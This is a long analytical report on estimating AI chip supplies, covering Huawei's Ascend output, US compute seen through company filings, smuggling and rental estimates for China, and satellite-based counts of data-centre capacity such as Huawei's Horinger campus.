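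The number of stacks is hard to estimate because it depends on several other unknowns. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM, and they expect about 30,000 by the end of 2026. They put the yield at roughly 35% for making the memory dies and 70% for stacking them, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable. If CXMT raised the die yield to 70% as well, the same wafers would produce twice as many stacks.

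The timing of the expansion also makes a big difference. If CXMT raises its HBM production steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, it would start about 210,000 HBM wafers that year. But Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so the chips finished in 2026 would come from only the 110,000 or so wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026.

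Huawei also has leftover foreign memory, which Epoch AI estimates by subtraction. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of a stockpile of 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used these to make about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80%, that would have taken 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

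A remainder like this is very sensitive to the starting figure. If Huawei had received 90% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for 410,000 chips, almost 50% more.

### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that it will make 1.5 million:

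| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The prediction for Chinese HBM held up well, since 240,000 chips is close to the original 250,000, although the 950DT uses fewer stacks than the 910C. The 950PR in the first row is a surprise because Huawei designed it to work without HBM. Its memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's, so Huawei aims the chip at the stage when a language model processes the user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

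The formula therefore gave a ceiling only on Huawei's output of chips that use HBM. A company that is short of one part has good reason to design a product without it, and an analyst who keeps using the old list of parts will underestimate the company's output.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. The match is weak confirmation because half of Epoch AI's total and the Journal's figure may both come from Huawei. That half is the 750,000 950PRs, which Epoch AI takes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI also takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the two research groups would share any error there. The estimate for smuggled HBM is the most speculative. Epoch AI derives it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted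 memory to China.

Huawei's public statements give a mixed picture. In September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its next training chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An admission of shortage is usually more believable than a boast, although this one also advertised demand for the chips. Around the same time Eric Xu, a head of the company, said that Ascends now outsold Nvidia's chips in China, while the company acknowledged that market-share data were hard to collect (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). The claim is plausible, but Nvidia was selling so little in China by then that Huawei did not need large sales to overtake it.

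Some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s because each chip is far more powerful than Huawei's. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. If Huawei secretly made twice as many chips as estimated, its share would still be below 8%. An outsider could therefore confidently reject a claim that Huawei had matched Nvidia. A claim that Huawei's output had grown by 50% in a year would be much harder to check, because the uncertainty in each year's figure is about as large as the growth.

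Huawei is not China's only maker of AI chips. ChinaTalk estimated how many each company had supplied in total, by dates that vary between mid-2025 and early 2026:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 |
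| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,700 |

These add up to about 904,000 H100e, roughly twice the legal imports, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. Part of the uncertainty is about the chips' speed. Published ratings for versions of the 910B, for instance, range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. The total omits at least two small makers that have published no specifications. ChinaTalk calls this computing power "homegrown", although it includes the Huawei chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory.

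### What Beijing can learn about American compute

An analyst in Beijing who wants to estimate American computing power has more data. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If 80% of that came from computing products and the average chip cost $45,000, Nvidia sold about 1.9 million chips that quarter. If the average was $60,000, it sold about 1.4 million. The range is wide because Nvidia has just begun shipping a new generation, Vera Rubin, and outsiders do not yet have good evidence of its price.

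The filing also helps show where the chips went. According to secwatch.observer, $60.1 billion of the revenue came from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, and Nvidia named five cloud providers receiving Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, an early sign of how much it plans to produce. Some of these chips go to other countries, because American cloud companies also build abroad and some of Nvidia's customers are foreign.

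Chips that American companies design for their own use are harder to count because there is no public sale to a final customer, but they are too important to leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs alone at almost 4 million H100e, several times Huawei's entire output to date.

You and colleagues estimate Google's purchases from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025 and said that custom chips made up around 65% of this, or $13 billion. Google's share was probably about $12 billion. The estimate for 2024 was firmer because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Google and Meta were Broadcom's main customers for custom AI chips, so subtracting Meta's spending left at most $7–7.5 billion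 for Google.

TPUs have no market price to divide spending by, so You and colleagues estimate one. They add up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then add Broadcom's profit, which they put at about 60% of the selling price. This gives about $4,100 for one recent TPU, the v6e, and $12,000 for its successor, the v7. A budget of $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of the first or 1 million of the second. Total computing power would differ less because the v7 is faster, but the mix of chips still has a large effect. When they revised their assumptions in January 2026, mainly about which TPUs Google was buying when, their chip count rose by 5% and their estimate of computing power by 36%.

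Amazon is another large source of uncertainty. You and colleagues think it had deployed between 2 and 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. They reach this range largely by judging that the roughly 1.3 million chips at its two big Trainium2 sites are about half of the total. The difference between 2 and 3 million Trainium2s is about 670,000 H100e, or three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Beijing's errors about the United States could therefore be larger in absolute terms than Washington's errors about Huawei, but much smaller as a share of the total.

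Government use is the biggest gap in these counts. Epoch AI sorts chips by owner and has categories for the large cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, but none for American military or intelligence agencies. If an agency rents computing power from Amazon or Microsoft, Epoch counts the chips as Amazon's or Microsoft's. If it buys servers through a dealer, Nvidia's revenue includes the chips but does not show who bought them. Beijing could therefore use public accounts to estimate reasonably well how many chips American companies have sold, but not how many of them are used for classified work.

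### Production moves out of sight

US policy is speeding up China's switch to domestic suppliers, which reduces the evidence available from foreign companies. Export controls have cut off or reduced the H20 sales recorded in Nvidia's accounts, as well as Huawei's supply of TSMC dies and Samsung memory. Beijing is also encouraging the switch by allowing H200 imports only case by case. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, analysts expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 about two-thirds of Huawei's chips already use memory that could come from Chinese suppliers.

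Outsiders can estimate the total capacity of Chinese factories, but that total is a poor guide to how many AI chips they make. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced production at about 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 a month at the end of 2026. SMIC makes phone processors on the same lines as AI chips, and Patel and colleagues calculate that a single-digit percentage of its capacity could be enough for more than a million dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Huawei is also building its own factories, some through affiliated companies, and chips made there would not involve even a sale from SMIC to Huawei that outsiders could track.

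For now, China makes so little HBM that the supply gives analysts a useful limit on its AI chip output, but that limit will loosen. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable HBM, excluding smuggled and stockpiled memory, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. By then the power of each chip will hold Huawei back more than it does now, and analysts will need to know more about designs and yields inside Chinese factories.

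Foreign equipment suppliers' accounts will still provide some evidence, since Chinese factories still import much of their equipment. Besi, a listed company that makes machines for bonding dies together, reports its sales to China every quarter. China's share of its revenue rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. That suggests Chinese companies are investing in advanced packaging, though the machines could be for phone chips or memory as well as AI chips.

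Chinese companies that sell shares at home also have to publish accounts. CXMT's filings for its stock market listing indicate that ordinary memory brought in roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue of about $8.6 billion, so HBM sales were probably no more than about $86 million. At $15 per gigabyte, a typical price for foreign HBM, that would buy enough memory for only about 45,000 910Cs. The number would be higher if CXMT sold its HBM cheaply, but the estimate supports the view that Chinese HBM played almost no part in Huawei's 2025 output. The filings are much less useful for predicting future HBM production, because Wang and colleagues found that the prospectus, which sets out how CXMT will spend the money it raises, does not mention HBM.

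## Customs data, smuggling cases and rented computing

Nvidia's accounts often do not show where its chips end up. A buyer in Singapore or Malaysia might install its chips there, rent them to a Chinese company over the internet, or send them on to China in breach of American export rules. Analysts use customs records, court cases, cloud contracts and interviews with chip dealers to find out.

### When two customs offices disagree

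Mirror statistics compare what one country's customs office records as exports with what its trading partner's office records as imports. If a smuggler deceives one office but not the other, the totals will differ.

In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for servers. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or 84% of China's figure.

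The higher number comes from China, the country the chips were not supposed to reach. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so an importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The exporter has more reason to lie, because American rules already restricted the re-export of these chips, and in July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for moving the most powerful ones out of the country or through it.

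A seizure in Malaysia shows how export and import records could disagree. On 15 October 2026 officers inspected the free trade zone at the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that the servers had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, neither of which officials would name. If the shipment had gone through, Malaysia would have had no record of servers leaving, but the destination might have recorded servers arriving.

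Legal trade can also produce a gap. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes exports from goods in transit or transshipment, which only pass through a port or airport on their way elsewhere. Such goods may never enter Malaysia's export statistics. Countries also tend to record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The two customs offices might also file the same machine under different product codes. Other differences matter little here. For example, import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but that would explain a gap of only a few per cent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.

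Even servers missing from Malaysia's records do not necessarily contain banned chips. Some could be ordinary servers, and others could contain H20 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until April 2025.

More detailed data could help to separate these explanations. A quirk in how the two countries keep records should have produced a similar gap before the export controls, and for other kinds of computer too. Smuggling should produce a gap that grows when the controls tighten. It should also involve very expensive machines, since the servers that Malaysia seized were worth about $400,000 each, many times the price of an ordinary server. Until someone rules out the innocent explanations, it is better to treat $3.2 billion as a rough upper limit on the smuggling that this mismatch could reflect than as a measurement of smuggling.

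Records from further up the supply chain are ambiguous in the same way. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Smuggling could explain some of that rise, but so could Malaysia's boom in data centres or a rush to buy before a planned American rule took effect. Two months of trade at that level would exceed the $3.2 billion gap, so many servers probably stayed in Malaysia even if all the missing ones were smuggled.

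The Malaysian government may be able to settle the question, because it can look at individual customs declarations. In November 2026, deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that local authorities would review whether companies had re-exported chips illegally (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). But Malaysia has a stake in the answer, because its data centre operators want to keep buying American chips and a finding of large-scale smuggling would make that harder.

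### National shares

Customs records can also show roughly where AI chips go. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer that combines these records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the combined data show that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

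The main weakness of this method is that customs offices have no separate category for AI chips. According to World Trade Atlas, a site that analyses trade data, the standard product codes group them with ordinary processors, memory and personal computers. An analyst has to guess how much of each trade flow is AI hardware, then divide by an assumed price to get a number of chips. Each country's share of the total should be more reliable than its chip count, because a price that is 10% too high for every country lowers all the counts by the same proportion and leaves the shares unchanged. This helps less with China, which buys a different mix of chips and makes many of its own.

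Rerouting is another problem, because a chip may appear to have stayed in Malaysia if a smuggler hides the last leg of its journey from customs. Such errors hardly affect the American share, but they matter for China's because it is small. The world's stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so counting 200,000 H100e in Malaysia instead of China would lower China's share by one percentage point.

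ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the same 20 million. That is close to the explorer's 10%, but it is only a partial check because ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI. Adding up known data centres would probably miss more of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was very limited.

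### From alleged cases to a total

Estimates of chip smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI collected a dozen from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of that computing power.

The larger case, at about 141,000 H100e, involves the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company that posed as the customer. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

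The other, at up to 111,000 H100e, is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 or so might have gone to China, but might also have been in a warehouse or with another legal owner. As with mirror statistics, a mismatch shows that something is missing from one of the records but not where it went.

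Only a few of the smaller cases come with firmer evidence. In one, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

To get from these cases to a total, Epoch AI has to allow for allegations that are false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody has noticed. In simplified form, the calculation is:

smuggled compute = compute in alleged cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

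For the middle term, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It then subtracts about another 20% for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoint of each assumption, the total for the alleged cases falls from about 280,000 H100e to about 150,000.

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has come to light, and nobody has measured it. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because that is roughly how much tax evasion the authorities detect. It expects the rate to be higher than for drug smuggling, because a smuggler who gets caught once may leave records of many earlier shipments. The report gives the bottom of its 90% range as 10%, and the top as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Starting from 150,000 H100e, the choice of rate has a huge effect:

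| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate, as the table does, gives almost the same range, so better evidence on the individual cases would narrow the estimate very little.

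Dividing by a single rate also assumes that large schemes are as likely to escape notice as small ones, which seems doubtful because a $2.5 billion operation needs many buyers, shippers and staff. If Supermicro and Megaspeed were the only cases of their size, and the 25% rate applied only to the ten smaller ones, the total would be about 220,000 H100e rather than 600,000. But the Supermicro case became public long after the US government first blocked shipments to the front company, so other large investigations may still be secret.

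### Estimating from the dealers' side

Epoch AI also estimates the trade from sales inside China, by multiplying the number of dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. Dealers have to find customers, so they are fairly visible. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

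Both numbers are very uncertain, especially the second. For 2024, Epoch AI puts the number of dealers at 38 to 150 and their average sales at about 200 to 12,000 chips. The market would be 120,000 chips a year if 75 dealers sold 1,600 each, and 1.8 million if 150 sold 12,000 each. Epoch AI allows for even larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in that period, and that a single reseller had handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI then scales the result up because it assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips go straight to the user without passing through a dealer.

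Advertisements are weak evidence of stock because they cost almost nothing to post and several dealers can offer the same servers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found dozens of Chinese vendors listing restricted Nvidia chips on AliExpress, an online marketplace. In October 2026, one company claimed on another platform to have 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips waiting in Malaysia. If true, that would be 640 chips, at eight per server, but a trader might advertise goods it only hopes to obtain.

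The dealer method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is reasonably close to the 530,000 from the alleged cases. The two estimates should be somewhat close if both methods work, because chips that leave the legal supply chain should later turn up for sale. But the estimates share some sources. Five of the twelve cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of evidence from dealers, and some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may have been those in the Supermicro indictment.

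Epoch AI's headline figure combines the two estimates in a simulation. Each run draws one value from each estimate and averages them, giving more weight to the alleged cases. The median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It is closer to the dealer estimate, even though that estimate has less weight, because both distributions include some extremely high values that pull the averages up.

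Averaging also makes the range narrower than either original range, because an extreme draw from one method is usually paired with a more ordinary draw from the other. This is reasonable if each method is partly right and their errors are independent. An analyst who thinks one method is right but doesn't know which should keep a range of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

The customs data allow a rough comparison that doesn't rely on dealers or a guessed detection rate. At the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap would buy servers equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. If the whole gap was smuggling, this one route would account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. That share is plausible, but so are the shares that a much higher or lower total would imply.

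### Three estimates with common ancestors

The first of the main public estimates came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk took this figure for 2024 and added a simulation of its own for 2025. Epoch AI compares the results with its own:

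| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's total is about 23% above the others' in chips but 47% above in H100e, so much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. For 2024, ChinaTalk treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS had assumed that about a third were older, slower A100s.

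The three estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI uses CNAS's method for calculating dealers' sales and CNAS's ranges for both inputs. The two later estimates also rely on the same Financial Times report and the same indictment. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. Repeated citation can make the agreement look even stronger. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, which is close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 and should not be counted as a fourth estimate.

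A single news story can also shift these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro case became public. An estimate that allows for undiscovered smuggling already includes some chips that will later come to light, so a new case should raise the total only if it is larger than expected. The Supermicro case probably was, since Epoch AI counts it as 141,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's previous median for the year.

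C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips named in documents. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts, and most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, the group also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

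These numbers are very small (the shipments equal about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap), and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade. They are useful because they don't depend on assumptions about detection rates or dealers' sales. A single procurement record can refute a university's claim that it has no banned chips, and a handful of good cases refutes the claim that export controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China.

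Claims about the size of the trade are much harder to check. ChinaTalk says that China may have smuggled in about as much computing power as it imported legally. Legal imports come to about 460,000 H100e, well inside Epoch AI's range for smuggling, so either could have been larger.

### Foreign chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company can use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance had been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s (about 37,500 H100e). Such deals were generally legal under American rules at the time, and many ran for five to seven years.

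None of these chips would appear in Chinese customs data or smuggling estimates. A Chinese company could truthfully say it owns few advanced chips while having access to a great many.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e of computing power abroad, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. If that is right, they rent more computing power abroad than China has made at home. The estimate starts with known projects, the most important being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. It then adds ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, based on tender documents and press reports. Finally, it multiplies the result to allow for unreported deals, but the multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate for smuggling.

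King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives only an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out their chips leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that cloud companies have set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers this to about 9 million. The true figure would be that high only if Chinese companies rented every remaining chip.

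The lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. King and ChinaTalk therefore disagree much less than a range of 670,000 to 9 million suggests. They differ mainly in how much they add for unreported deals. Even the lower bound could be too high, because a reported contract may include chips that the provider has not installed yet.

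The range is so wide because the public data list chips by owner, and Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Cloud companies know who their customers are but do not publish that information. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their computing power went to Chinese companies, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it never took effect. As far as King knows, the US government does not receive the figures either.

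It is also unclear how useful the rented chips are. Their distance from China should matter little for training, because the chips then mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the Carnegie Endowment's examples include training. ChinaTalk argues that the delay in sending data over long distances probably prevents Chinese companies from using the chips for large training runs, but this is unconvincing. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

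It can be hard to tell smuggled chips from rented ones. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips belong in the smuggling total if they are in China, and in the rental total if they are in a Southeast Asian data centre with Chinese customers. Moving them from one total to the other would change both estimates but not the amount of compute available to Chinese companies, so the overall total may be more reliable than either estimate.

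ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips, is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same number by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, which makes the match more impressive than the agreement among the smuggling estimates. But the second writer admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. One match between two rough estimates does not justify narrowing the first article's range much.

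Outsiders can hope for better data on rented chips than on smuggled ones, because the companies that rent them out already keep records and many of those companies are American. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, under a rule aimed at remote access. American officials could learn much more from the licence applications about who uses the chips in those countries. Unless Washington publishes that information, researchers elsewhere and the Chinese government will have to rely on its account of what the applications contain.

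## Satellite images, cooling and power

Nearly all the electricity an AI chip uses turns into heat, and a building with tens of thousands of chips usually needs large machines outside to remove it. An outsider can count those machines in commercial satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out roughly how many chips the building could hold, without help from the country that owns it.

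### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centres, describes a public version of this method. An analyst first has to find the site, usually through a news story, a company announcement or a building permit. After the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In China a building often covers the substation, so only the cables are visible.

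The analyst then identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans, which takes an image with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI has a statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts the size of a unit and its fans into the heat it can remove. The next step is:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

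IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Finally, the analyst converts power into chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for overhead. A chip rated at 800 watts would need about 1,400 watts, so a building with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 72,000 of them, or fewer if some racks are empty.

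Each step can go wrong. Epoch AI once estimated that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin had 1.5 gigawatts of IT power because its researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The mistake was noticed because the number was implausible for a building of that size, but an error that only doubled the estimate might have gone unnoticed.

Even if the analyst identifies the cooling equipment correctly, its specifications suggest that its true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

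The type of chip can matter even more. Satellite images do not show it, so Epoch AI usually infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre by computing power is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. At Huawei's largest well-studied site, the figure is about 2.1 kilowatts because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who was wrong about who made a building's chips could misjudge its computing power by a factor of 2.5.

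### Huawei's campus at Horinger

That site is in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling at all. Cottier and Bye concluded that this zone probably did not contain powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as typical servers. That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

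Cooling equipment on a roof does not prove that anyone has switched on the computers below. A satellite records the different colours in an image at slightly different moments, so moving fan blades leave coloured "ghosts", and these appeared on several of the cooling towers. Another image seemed to show water vapour above at least one tower. Together with finished exteriors and parked cars, these signs indicated that three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline:

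| Date | Buildings running | IT power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 | 141,000 |

The first three dates are when the images were taken, so each building may have started earlier. For example, the third building to open was still unfinished in an image from May 2026, and the timeline's next image of that zone is from August.

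The power figures in the table are lower than estimates based on cooling alone because Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216.

Cottier and Bye assumed that each building's racks held the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that the three running buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared this with estimates of Huawei's sales. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible, but the check is weak because they had used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume.

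The range for Horinger's computing power is wide, but even the top of it is only about 13% of Colossus 2's, and the central estimate is about 7%. Horinger uses 18% as much electricity as Colossus 2, so comparing the two sites by electricity alone would make Huawei look far closer to the American frontier than it is.

### What China could stop publishing

Several of the inputs to the Horinger estimate did not come from images:

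| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Type, size and number of cooling units | Satellite images |
| Which buildings were running | Satellite images |
| Whether the servers are for AI | Cooling in the images and Huawei's documents |
| Share of racks occupied | Reported figure for the whole Horinger New Area |
| Type of chip | Outside estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Speed of the 910C | Huawei's disclosures |
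| When the fourth building was finished | Local government announcement |
| Chips planned for the fifth building | Reports of Huawei's plans |

The occupancy figure is the most questionable of these. It is an average for a development zone, which may not fit Huawei's buildings, and officials who have encouraged a building boom have a reason to report full racks. Even without this figure, an analyst who assumed that between half and all of the racks were occupied would estimate about 53,000 to 107,000 H100e, which is still within the range that Cottier and Bye give.

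Forecasts would lose more accuracy if China stopped releasing its plans. Images show a fifth building going up, but the expectation that it will have room for 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips comes from reports. Without such plans, outsiders would have to wait for the cooling equipment to appear and then guess which chip it is meant to cool.

Estimates for a second site in Inner Mongolia rest on less information. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts, which would make it larger than Horinger, but marks ByteDance's role as owner and user of the chips as speculative. Without any sighting of moving fans or vapour, it estimates opening dates by assuming that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. That assumption can be badly wrong. One of the Horinger buildings lacked only a few cooling towers in February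 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge it operational until May 2026.

### Checks against known sites

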